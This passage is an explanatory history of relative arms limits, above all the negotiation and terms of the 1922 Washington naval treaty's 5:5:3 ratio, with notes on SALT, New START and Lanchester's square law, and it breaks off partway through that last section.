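# Parity, ratios and equal ceilings in arms limitation agreements, from battleships to AI compute

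## What a limit on relative strength is

Arms control is any agreement by states to regulate some part of their military capability. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) defines it broadly, covering the location, amount, readiness and type of forces, weapons or facilities. Some of these agreements set relative limits, which fix how much of a weapon each party may have compared with the others. A relative limit leaves the weapon legal and every party armed. The main naval powers accepted relative limits on battleships in 1922, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted them on nuclear missiles in the 1970s, and some recent proposals would extend them to the computing power used for artificial intelligence.

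### Freezes, ratios, ceilings and cuts

A relative limit can take several forms. A freeze holds each party at what it already has or is building, which preserves any inequality that exists at signing. A ratio gives the parties unequal shares in a stated proportion, such as 5:5:3. An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for each party, regardless of what each has at the time. An equal reduction requires each party to give up the same number or the same percentage of its weapons.

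Unlike a ratio or an equal ceiling, parity is a rough equality of military position. It is judged by what two forces could do to each other, and their numbers may or may not be equal.

Suppose State A has 100 units of some weapon and State B has 60. The forms would treat them as follows.

| Form | State A | State B | Result (A and B) | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | builds no more | builds no more | 100 and 60 | 60% |
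| Ratio of 5:3, with A's share at 50 | scraps 50 | scraps 30 | 50 and 30 | 60% |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | builds no more | may build 40 | 100 and up to 100 | up to 100% |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | scraps 20 | may build 20 | 80 and up to 80 | up to 100% |
| Equal ceiling of 60 | scraps 40 | builds no more | 60 and 60 | 100% |
| Equal cut of 20 units | scraps 20 | scraps 20 | 80 and 40 | 50% |
| Equal cut of 20 percent | scraps 20 | scraps 12 | 80 and 48 | 60% |

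The effect of a freeze depends heavily on the words "or is building." If B has 20 half-finished units in its factories and the freeze lets B complete them, B ends up with 80, and its strength relative to A rises by a third, even though the freeze was supposed to change nothing. The American-Soviet *Interim Agreement* (1972) similarly barred both countries from starting new fixed land-based missile launchers after July 1, 1972, but allowed them to finish the ones already under active construction.

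An agreement that sets a ratio must also set a level. Suppose state A has 100 units and state B has 60. At 5:3 with A's share set at 100, neither state has to do anything. The parties can also choose a ratio that differs from the present one. At 5:4 with A's share set at 80, A must scrap 20 units and B may build 4.

An equal ceiling allows B to build up to the limit, but B may lack the money or the factories to do so. The two states could be equal in law for the whole life of the treaty while their forces stay at 100 and 60. If B does build up to a ceiling of 100, the two states together will own 200 units instead of 160. Larsen and Wirtz accept that states might even agree to increase some kinds of armament if the increase made a crisis less dangerous.

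If A has 100 units and B has 60, cutting 20 from each removes a third of B's force but only a fifth of A's. After three such rounds, A would have 40 units and B none. Cutting both forces by the same percentage preserves the ratio between them, so a weaker state has good reason to ask whether "equal reductions" means equal amounts or equal percentages.

Real agreements mix these forms. The second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (reproduced by the American Presidency Project), set an equal ceiling on all long-range delivery systems. Within that ceiling, it also barred each side from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers, which amounts to a freeze.

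### How relative limits differ from bans and rules on use

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* sorts agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some block access to the underlying technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Others, like the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, forbid states to make or keep a weapon. Quantity limits allow a weapon but cap how many a state may have. Rules on use apply only once fighting has begun. For example, older maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship, however many submarines a navy owned.

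A ban is mathematically an equal ceiling of zero, but it is much easier to check than a higher ceiling. Finding one banned mine is enough to show a violation. Checking a ceiling of 100 missiles requires counting all of them, and the parties must first agree on what counts as a missile.

Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. They also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, which is why states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. Relative limits tend to appear where states won't accept a ban because the weapon is too useful to give up. The American-Soviet treaties had very complicated rules, but Lamberth and Scharre argue that it helped that only two countries had to agree and that the rules covered what each built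 in peacetime rather than what it did in a war.

### What the agreements count

An agreement's unit of account is the thing it counts. The 1922 treaty counted tons of capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines any future capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a caliber of more than 8 inches.

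In the 1970s the main unit was the strategic launcher, the underground silo or submarine tube from which a missile of intercontinental range is fired. Each side could count the other's launchers with its own intelligence systems. Warheads were harder to count because of the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), a set of warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. One launcher might hold one warhead or ten. The 1979 treaty used a counting rule, a convention that assigns a number to a weapon whose actual load can't be observed. Any launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with MIRVs counted as a MIRV launcher, regardless of what it held.

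Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and an agreement could measure it in chips or arithmetic operations. Lamberth and Scharre mention restrictions on computing hardware as one possible way to verify an agreement on military AI.

The dates that matter most are these:

- **1922.** Five powers signed the Washington naval treaty. It capped the replacement tonnage of capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three figures make the ratio 5:5:3.
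- **1930.** The London Naval Treaty put national tonnage limits on cruisers. By the figures in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, the United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers and Japan 108,400.
- **1936.** A second London treaty still limited the size of each ship, but the limits on national totals were gone. Davis (1936), who led the American delegation, called their loss regrettable but unavoidable.
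- **1972.** The *Interim Agreement* froze American and Soviet missile launchers at unequal numbers. On submarines the maximum was 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.
- **1974.** After a meeting at Vladivostok the two governments recorded equal ceilings in an exchange that the U.S. State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* preserves: 2,400 delivery vehicles each, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs.
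- **1979.** The second SALT treaty repeated the figure of 2,400 and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981.
- **2010.** The United States and Russia signed New START. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) gives its ceilings for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all.
- **February 2026.** New START expired on February 5. As Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, no legally binding limit on American and Russian strategic weapons remains.

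### Why rivals accept a limit

In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the classic statement of arms control's purposes: to make war less likely, to reduce its scope and violence if it happens, and to lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. These purposes assume that hostile states almost always have important common interests in military policy, the area where one would expect their conflict to be sharpest. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis calls this the fundamental postulate of arms control.

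Saving money is the most obvious of those interests. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggests that two rivals may save money by forgoing measures that "tend to cancel out" when both take them. Suppose A goes from 100 weapons to 150 and B from 60 to 90. Together they have paid for 80 new weapons, and B still has 60 percent of A's strength. The strategist Bernard Brodie considered savings the most convincing of the usual aims of arms control. According to a note by Michael Krepon for the Stimson Center, Brodie argued in 1976 that war between the superpowers was extremely unlikely anyway and that arms control could do little to change the odds. But Schelling warned in his 1960 essay that the kind of arms control he favored might cost more, because it aimed to make retaliatory forces more secure, not necessarily smaller.

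A limit also makes the other side's plans easier to predict. Larsen and Wirtz explain that without one, a government tends to read any news about a rival's forces in the worst light and to answer each new program with one of its own. The rival does the same. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety leave the other less safe. If B has accepted a maximum of 60, A's planners can prepare for 60 rather than the 90 that B might otherwise build. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that such agreements at their best provide predictability and prevent dangerous and costly buildups.

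That benefit depends on being able to verify compliance. Lamberth and Scharre cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the openness this requires can also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war.

Both sides may also accept a limit because neither expects to win the race. A weaker state can gain from a limit that confirms its weakness if its richer rival would otherwise build at full speed. B may prefer having 60 to its rival's 100 over having 80 to its rival's 200. The head of the Japanese delegation in 1921 reasoned roughly this way, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan would accept limits, and in return the American fleet would shrink and threaten Japan less. The stronger state can gain too, because its lead is worth less if its legislature may refuse to pay for the next round of building. In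 the United States in 1921, there were loud demands to spend the money at home.

None of this requires the parties to trust each other. Schelling thought open distrust might even help, because pretended trust makes it harder to see where the common interest lies. The arrangement holds because each side expects that if it exceeds the limits, the other will too. After New START expired, for example, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them.

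### Why a number is not the same as security

The parties agree on a number in order to be safe, but the number does not reliably make them safe. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* describes the early hope that equal numbers of strategic weapons would remove the temptation to strike first, since neither side could expect to destroy the other's forces. It argues that MIRVs undid this, because an attacker could then hope to overwhelm fixed missile sites even when both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads.

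An example shows why. Suppose A and B each have 100 missiles in 100 silos, and one warhead destroys one silo. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker must fire its whole force to destroy the other's, and has no missiles left. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker fires 10 missiles and keeps 90. Real warheads miss or fail, so a careful attacker would send two to each silo, which still uses only 20 missiles. The ceiling is 100 missiles in both cases, but in the second case each government has a strong reason to shoot first in a crisis.

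Schelling made the general point in 1960, when he wrote that whether a limit makes war less likely is very unlikely to depend closely on whether it means more weapons or fewer. Missile submarines are welcome on both sides if they are good at surviving an attack and retaliating, but not if they are good at getting close for a surprise attack. By the mid-1980s he thought that negotiators had lost sight of this. Krepon's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) recounts his complaint that interest had shifted "from the character of weapons to their numbers." Schelling wanted agreements to favor weapons that an enemy could not destroy in a first strike and that were no use for launching one. Krepon agrees with most of this but defends the counting. He argues that numbers are a way to tell whether countries are holding steady or becoming more dangerous, and that reducing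 them helps hold the wider non-proliferation system together.

A harder disagreement is about whether the parties have similar aims. Jervis observes that the classic theory treats the two sides as interchangeable. If A and B both fear attack and neither wants to start a war, then making both forces safe from attack is good for both, and an equal ceiling on the right weapons may help. But many theorists of deterrence picture one state that defends the existing order and another that wants to overturn it. If B wants to overturn it, A's lead may be keeping the peace, and an agreement that gives B equality would remove that lead. Jervis notes a historical case for each view: threats and insecurity may have brought on the First World War, while British conciliation failed to prevent the Second.

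Even two peaceful states may need their weapons for different purposes. The United States relied on its nuclear forces to protect Western Europe as well as itself, and some American strategists concluded that the nuclear balance must not become so stable that nobody would believe the United States would use those weapons first. Jervis thinks they overstated the problem, because a limited war can get out of control, and fear of that also deters attack. If the strategists were right, though, equal numbers would have put the United States at a disadvantage, because it needed its forces to do more.

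## How the 5:5:3 ratio was set in Washington

The 5:5:3 ratio came out of a conference in Washington from November 12, 1921 to February 6, 1922. The United States, Britain (on behalf of its whole empire), Japan, France and Italy negotiated over navies, and China, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal joined them for parallel talks on the Pacific and the Far East. The Americans proposed the ratio for the three largest navies on the first day. Almost three months of bargaining did not change the ratio, but it did change how many ships each country kept and what Japan received for accepting the smaller share.

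### The building programs of 1916 to 1921

In 1916 the US Congress approved 16 new battleships and battlecruisers as part of its biggest naval expansion up to that point. When the conference opened, American shipyards had finished one and were building the other 15. Some of those were more than 80 percent complete, and the government had spent over $330 million on the unfinished ships.

Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. According to Hansard (1921), the record of debates in the British Parliament, by February 1921 Japan had just completed the battleship Nagato and expected to complete her sister ship, the Mutsu, in the middle of the year. Four more large ships were due in 1923, and Japan planned another ten.

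Britain still had the largest fleet, but it had built most of those ships before anyone could learn from the war. In March 1921 a member of Parliament asked the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, how many capital ships incorporating the war's lessons each country would have if current plans went ahead. The answer, also in Hansard, was that in 1924 Britain would have one, the United States 18 and Japan eight. By 1925 Japan would have 11, and the British and American totals would be unchanged.

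All three governments lacked either money or voters willing to spend it. The U.S. Naval Institute describes food shortages, strikes and recessions in the surviving great powers in the first years after the war. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), an American critic of the treaty put naval spending at nearly half of national revenue in Japan and less than a tenth in the United States. In 1921, Japan's finance minister, Takahashi, opposed large increases for the armed services, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. U.S. Senator William Borah tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's funds and introduced a resolution directing the president to call a conference on arms limitation.

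President Warren Harding resisted Borah's resolution until both houses passed a modified version, then took control of the plan. According to the Naval Institute, he told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, that the Americans would talk sweetly at first, and if that failed they would say "God damn you, it's a race!" He wanted an offer drastic enough to convince the country that he was sincere, so that Congress would pay for more ships if other governments refused.

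### Hughes's opening offer

Hughes, who presided over the conference, made the offer in his opening speech. The U.S. Senate's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921) contains the speech and the full American proposal. Hughes set out four principles. The powers would abandon all their capital ship programs, whether under way or planned. They would also scrap some older ships. The limits would reflect each navy's existing strength. Capital ship tonnage would be the measure of naval strength, with smaller warships allowed in proportion.

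He then named the ships that each country would give up:

| | New ships to scrap or stop | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 |

The tonnage given for the new ships is what they would have had when finished. Britain had already scrapped some of its 19 older ships. Japan would also cancel eight ships it had planned but not begun. The United States would give up far more tonnage than Britain or Japan, including unfinished ships on which it had already spent a great deal.

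After the scrapping, the United States would have 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. Nobody would lay down a new one for ten years, a pause that became known as the naval holiday. When building resumed, replacement ships would bring the American and British fleets to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 300,000. The treaty's final limits were slightly higher, though some later accounts give these figures instead.

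Hughes wanted the same 5:5:3 ratio for nearly all other warships. Under his proposal, the United States and Britain could each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000. The limits for submarines were 90,000 and 54,000 tons, and for aircraft carriers 80,000 and 48,000. The Americans proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because a country could too easily adapt commercial planes for military use.

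Hughes postponed the question of France and Italy, saying that the war had distorted the size of their navies. Their claims raised a different problem, because each country cared about its position relative to the other as well as to the three leading naval powers.

Arthur Balfour, head of the British delegation, called the offer "bold and statesmanlike," The National Interest reports. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted it in principle. According to The Spectator (1921), Kato added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's but would suggest some changes to the tonnages.

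### How the choice of baseline produced the ratio

The American navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the government, had the job of preparing recommendations for the conference. It worked from what the United States needed and did not want to start from existing strength. Lawrence Douglas's study of the submarine question sums up the board's outlook as a belief that second best in naval strength meant last. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and Admiral William Pratt dropped the board's approach and started from the ships each country already had.

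Hughes preferred to base the ratio on existing strength because there was no limit to what nations could claim to need. He told the delegates that one nation is as free to compete as another, and that each can find grounds for what it does. If Japan argued that its position in the western Pacific required a larger share, the United States could argue that it had two oceans to defend, and Britain could point to an empire that spanned several. Nobody could settle those claims by measurement, but all the delegations could look up the number and size of existing ships.

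But the delegations still had to agree on what counted as a ship. A half-built battleship can't fight, yet the country that owns it may be only a year from a finished one. The lists that Hughes presented and the ship tonnages later written into the treaty make it possible to estimate the effect of different answers:

| What counts as existing strength | United States | Japan | Japan's share of the American total |
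|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships only | 730,000 tons | 450,000 tons | about 62% |
| Finished ships, with the Mutsu counted as finished | 730,000 tons | 480,000 tons | about 66% |
| Finished ships plus all the new ships on Hughes's scrap list at full tonnage | 1,350,000 tons | 740,000 tons | about 55% |

These figures are rough because the two navies rated displacement differently, which could shift the results by a few points, and because the finished ships include old vessels of little use in battle. Even so, changing the rule alone moves Japan's share by more than ten points.

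The American experts chose a method between the extremes, giving each unfinished ship partial credit. According to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*, a half-built ship counted for half its tonnage. This favored the United States, which had more large ships in its yards than Japan and had brought several of them close to completion. In a telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that on this basis Japan's true position was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6." He presented 10:6, which is the same as 5:3, as a generous rounding up. The Press Association's *Limited Navies* reported American officials' claim that the various methods of counting gave Japan between 45 and 60 tons for every 100 American tons, and that the United States had accepted the highest figure.

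There was a fair argument for counting unfinished ships. The Americans were offering to destroy theirs, and excluding them would have given the United States no credit for its largest sacrifice and rewarded whichever country had happened to finish its ships first. But Hughes's partial-credit rule assumed that the United States would otherwise have completed its program, which was doubtful because senators were trying to cut off the money.

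The ratio also depended on when it was measured. The Admiralty forecast that Japan would have 44 percent as many modern ships as the United States in 1924 and 61 percent in 1925. The forecast ignored the ships' size, but it shows that two countries building at different speeds have no single "existing" ratio. Hughes measured the ratio in November 1921, when the American program was well advanced and most of Japan's new ships were not.

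### Japan's demand for 70 percent

Many officers in the Japanese navy believed it needed at least 70 percent of American strength to have a good chance against an American fleet crossing the Pacific. Their leading advocate in Washington, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, disagreed about the treaty with Japan's chief delegate, who had the same surname.

Kato Tomosaburo first asked publicly for a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent" in general tonnage, citing Japan's geographical position, in a statement that Hughes quoted to his ambassador. The statement added that Japan might want to come close to the larger navies in ships of a strictly defensive type. By the end of November the demand had become firmer and more specific. The Australian Press Association reported a rumor, advising readers to treat it with caution, that Kato had visited Hughes and Balfour to present his naval experts' case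 for 10:10:7.

Hughes told the ambassador, Charles Warren, to do his utmost to persuade Tokyo to accept 10:6, a ratio he said the American government regarded as essential. He wrote that allowing Japan more on general assumptions about national needs would bring back competitive building and amount to rejecting the whole proposal. He also denied having selected a ratio for Japan, saying he had taken existing naval strength and adjusted it in Japan's favor.

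The Japanese delegation argued from both geography and existing strength, and each argument had a weakness. Its claim to 70 percent rested mainly on geographic need, and Hughes could answer that every country could cite its own geography. In its campaign to save the Mutsu, the delegation argued about which ships already existed, which meant accepting Hughes's principle and disputing only the count.

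### What the decoded telegrams added

Hughes also learned about Japan's intentions from the Black Chamber, an American codebreaking office that was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. In the best known of these, sent on November 28, Tokyo told the delegates to try for 10 to 6.5. If they had to accept 10 to 6, they were to ask for a standstill on fortifications in the Pacific.

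According to the Naval Institute, the decoded cables gave the Americans an advantage by confirming what press reports from Tokyo were already saying an agreement would require. This is a more modest claim than saying the cables explain the whole result, which is easy to conclude because a negotiator who knows his opponent's lowest acceptable offer has little reason to offer more.

The rest of the record supports the modest version. Hughes had proposed 60 percent on November 12 and called it essential about a week later, before Tokyo sent the November 28 telegram. He could also learn much about Japan's position through ordinary diplomacy. In December, Warren reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* that he had had a full discussion with Japan's foreign minister, Uchida, whose policy was still to yield on the ratio as part of a general settlement. Warren had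 also heard that the Privy Council, the senior statesmen who advised the emperor, understood that Japan would not insist on 70 percent.

The telegrams probably did make it easier for Hughes to wait while Japan threatened deadlock. Officials can mislead an ambassador and newspapers can be wrong, but a government has less reason to deceive its own delegates. Hughes still gave way on the Mutsu and on bases, the two things Japan most wanted in exchange for the ratio.

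### Why Kato accepted 60 percent

Kato Tomosaburo had already reasoned that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as Japan's. The alternative to accepting 60 percent was an unrestricted naval race against a richer country that spent a much smaller share of its revenue on its navy. The finance minister's opposition to more naval spending suggests that some of Kato's colleagues in Tokyo agreed.

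The government in Tokyo also stopped treating the ratio as a naval question. Warren reported that Uchida told the Privy Council the matter had passed from the naval experts to the delegation, which would settle it as part of a wider settlement. Japan would join Britain, the United States and France in an agreement on the Pacific and the Far East. Uchida argued that those three countries would necessarily stand together, that Japan must not be isolated, and that a decision should rest on broader grounds than percentages. When some members asked what would happen to Japan's alliance with Britain, he replied that it had lost its purpose when Germany and Russia ceased to be first-rank powers, and the council was satisfied.

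Kato also got compensation in naval terms, and he plainly weighed more than the ratio when he judged the bargain. On December 1, he suggested to Balfour that the powers stop fortifying their Pacific territories, according to conference records preserved by the U.S. State Department. The eventual clause barred new bases across much of the western Pacific, so an American fleet would have less support there and a Japanese fleet 60 percent as large could defend Japan more effectively. Hughes could agree because he didn't expect Congress to pay for the bases anyway, as The National Interest explains. The American naval critic of 1922 thought Japan had won on this point. But Japanese naval officers kept fighting over the percentage for years, so the critic went too far in describing the quarrel over 60 or 70 percent as a cloud of dust thrown up to hide that win.

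By early December, the Japanese delegation had accepted the 5:5:3 ratio on conditions, according to the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*. Kato Kanji never accepted it, and the Naval Institute relates that when his government agreed, he swore, "War with America starts today!"

His anger was partly about who had made the decision. Diplomats ran the negotiations and limited every country's admirals to advising on technical matters. In his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the historian Ernest May writes that Hughes's proposal and its instant popularity surprised the admirals and left them powerless. He cites Sadao Asada's chapter on the Japanese navy, among others, as evidence that naval officers had prepared for the conference under illusions.

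### The battleship Mutsu

The American plan put the Mutsu on the scrap list as a ship that Japan had launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers objected that the navy had already commissioned her, which would have put her among the completed ships that each country could keep. The Press Association described her as 98 percent complete. Under a rule that counted unfinished ships in proportion to their completion, the last 2 percent hardly affected Japan's tonnage on paper, but it decided whether Japan could keep one of the most powerful battleships in the world.

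The Mutsu's quality was the difficulty for the other two governments. Hughes had planned to leave each navy one recently completed ship: the Hood for Britain, the Maryland for the United States and the Nagato for Japan. Keeping the Mutsu would give Japan two. Austen Chamberlain, speaking for the British government, later told the House of Commons that Britain had been ready to accept the original American plan if the others accepted it without qualification. He said that keeping the Mutsu gave Japan two ships of the latest design from after the 1916 Battle of Jutland, the main clash between British and German battleships, and appreciably disturbed the balance (Hansard, 1922).

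The talks reached deadlock over the Mutsu on November 30, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. The delegates continued negotiating at Hughes's home from December 12. The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* reported the solution two days later, after a long meeting between Hughes, Kato and Balfour. Japan would keep the Mutsu and give up older tonnage, in practice the battleship Settsu. The United States would finish two ships of the West Virginia class that Hughes had offered to destroy, and then scrap the North Dakota and the Delaware. Britain had no suitable ships near completion, so it would build two new ones and then scrap four old ones.

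The compromise therefore left the three navies with five more modern battleships than Hughes had proposed, because Japan would not give up one. Two of the five were new British ships, begun after the conference even though it had met to stop battleship building. The compromise also raised the treaty's tonnage ceilings by 5 percent, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, which preserved the ratio. But among the newest ships, which mattered most in a battle, the United States and Britain had three each and Japan had two, so Japan had two-thirds of the American number rather than three-fifths.

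### Why Britain accepted equality

Britain had been the leading naval power for generations, and the treaty gave it the same limit as the United States. Its government accepted this with surprisingly little resistance.

The simplest reason Britain agreed to the ratio is the Admiralty's forecast that, without an agreement, it would have one modern capital ship against 18 American ones in 1924. Catching up would require money the government did not think it could find. In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Erik Goldstein describes an empire at its greatest extent but badly overstretched, with revolts in Ireland and India, fighting in Egypt and Afghanistan, severe labor unrest at home and an economy weakened by four years of war. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, defined Britain's aim as keeping what it had obtained. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* cites a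 telegram from Curzon to Balfour that shows a fear that failure of the conference would lead to an arms race Britain could not afford and lacked the political will to endure.

Equality also fitted Britain's existing "One-Power standard", which required a navy as strong as that of any other single country. In December 1922 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain was maintaining the standard. Leo Amery, speaking for the Admiralty, replied that it would be maintained if the powers carried out the Washington agreement, according to Hansard. He called the capital ship the main standard of comparison, though not the only one. Because the treaty held the Americans to the same figure, Britain could meet its own policy cheaply, without having to build its way to equality.

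The treaty initially left Britain ahead of the United States, with 22 capital ships of 580,450 tons to America's 18 of 500,650, a lead of 16 percent in tonnage. Once both countries had made the changes that followed from the Mutsu settlement, the totals would be 558,950 and 525,850. The gap would close only as new ships replaced old ones. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, told his government in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922) that the British and American battle fleets would reach 15 ships each in 1942, and that until other countries built replacements, the Hood and the two new British ships would be the largest and most powerful warships in the world.

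The treaty also left Britain free to build as many cruisers as it liked. Over the next five years Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, and many of its admirals consoled themselves that the Royal Navy was still the strongest. Britain's larger concession was to end its 20-year-old alliance with Japan. The two countries replaced it with a looser pact that included the United States and France, to remove American suspicions that they would act together.

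### The terms of the treaty

The delegates signed the Five-Power Treaty on February 6, 1922. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States gives two sets of figures for capital ships, the fleet that each country could keep at first and the ceiling that would apply as it replaced them:

| | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Capital ship ceiling (tons) | Aircraft carrier ceiling (tons) |
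|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

France and Italy did not have to scrap any ships immediately and would come down to their ceilings as their ships aged. Each was allowed a third of the American tonnage in capital ships, which makes the full ratio roughly 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. In carriers, each was allowed 44 percent of the American tonnage. Japan was allowed 60 percent in both categories.

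Carriers were the only other class of ship for which the delegates agreed on national totals. The limits were far above the 80,000 and 48,000 tons Hughes had proposed. They left room for new construction, and each country could convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The treaty also limited individual ships. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With ships of that size, the ceilings allowed the United States and Britain 15 each and Japan nine. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, with an exception for two of up to 33,000, and could carry no gun larger than 8 inches. Any other new warship was limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

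These figures needed a common definition of tonnage, because a ship weighs much more when full of fuel. The delegates adopted "standard displacement," the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Existing ships kept the tonnage ratings their own navies had given them.

The treaty restricted alterations to stop countries from rebuilding old ships into new ones. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to a ship for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan could not change the number or caliber of a ship's main guns or thicken its side armor, except that Britain could finish armor work it had already begun on one ship. France and Italy had more freedom. A navy could replace a capital ship 20 years after its completion and start building the successor after 17. Apart from Britain's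 two ships and some early replacements for France and Italy, no country could lay down a capital ship until November 1931.

Each navy had to make its surplus ships unfit for war within six months of the treaty's entry into force and finish scrapping them within 18 months. It could sink them or break them up, and keep one at a time as a gunnery target. The powers also promised to tell one another the names, dates and dimensions of replacement ships, but they appointed no inspectors to check.

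The treaty entered into force on August 17, 1923, and was to last at least until December 31, 1936. To end it on that date, a party had to give notice by the end of 1934. Otherwise, the treaty would continue until two years after a party gave notice. Notice from any one of the five parties would end the treaty for all of them, and they would have to meet again within a year of receiving it. A party at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval security.

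## What 60 or 70 percent meant in a war at sea

Japan and the United States argued over ten percentage points because both navies expected the same battle. The American fleet would cross the Pacific to defend or recover the Philippines, then an American colony, and the two lines of battleships would meet in the western Pacific. Planners on each side wanted to know how large Japan's fleet had to be, relative to the American fleet, for Japan to win.

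### The 70 percent doctrine

The Japanese navy relied on a rule of thumb that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack must be at least 1.5 times the size of the defending fleet. At a ratio of 10 to 7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of what the rule required. At 10 to 6, it would be 1.67 times the size, which was more than enough. Japan therefore needed a fleet more than 66.7 percent the size of the American one, and even 10 to 6.5, the fallback that Tokyo approved in November 1921, would have left it slightly short.

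In his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Asada traces the 70 percent doctrine to 1907, when Japan's highest state council approved an Imperial National Defence Policy. War games and maneuvers later hardened it into what he calls an obsession. Its supporters described 70 percent as "a strength insufficient to attack and adequate for defense."

American officers used almost the same figure. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the chief of naval operations, said that the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan to make up for its poor bases in the Pacific, according to William Braisted's chapter in the same book. Three to two is exactly the 50 percent margin in the Japanese rule. The Japanese naval staff knew how the Americans were thinking, because Tokyo had obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan that October. Kato Kanji, the admiral who fought hardest for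 70 percent, thought it natural that the two navies' calculations agreed. He wrote that strategists who start from the same premises and reliable data should reach the same conclusions, and that this was why the Americans insisted on 60 percent and the Japanese on 70.

Japan planned to weaken the American fleet before the main battle. The model was the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, in which Japan destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway around the world. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Akiyama Saneyuki and Japanese Naval Doctrine* describes the battle plan written by Akiyama, a staff officer. Torpedo boats and destroyers would attack the Russians as they approached, the main fleets would fight by day, and the torpedo craft would return at night. The early torpedo attacks never took place, because the Russians entered the straits unseen. The battle showed that a fresh Japanese fleet could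 beat a tired Russian one, but the navy treated it as proof that the full sequence worked.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a way to estimate the result of such a battle. The Japanese navy had settled on its rule some years earlier, but one can use his equations to check what the rule assumes.

Suppose two fleets of identical ships open fire on each other and keep firing. Call the number of ships still afloat A on one side and B on the other, and let k be the rate at which one ship destroys enemy ships. Each fleet then shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other:

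dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and k, leaving dA/dB = B/A, or A dA = B dB. Integrating both sides shows that A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. When B reaches zero, the number of ships left on side A is therefore the square root of the starting value of A² − B².

Fighting strength grows with the square of numbers because a larger fleet has more ships firing and more ships the enemy must destroy. Its advantage also grows during the battle. If 10 ships fight 7, and each ship destroys a tenth of an enemy ship in every exchange, the fleets are at 9.3 and 6 after one exchange and at 8.7 and about 5.1 after two. The larger fleet began with 1.43 times as many ships and now has 1.72 times as many.

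The two ratios that Japan and the United States disputed give these results:

- At 10 against 7, the squares are 100 and 49. The difference is 51, and its square root is about 7.1, so the larger fleet wins with about seven ships left.
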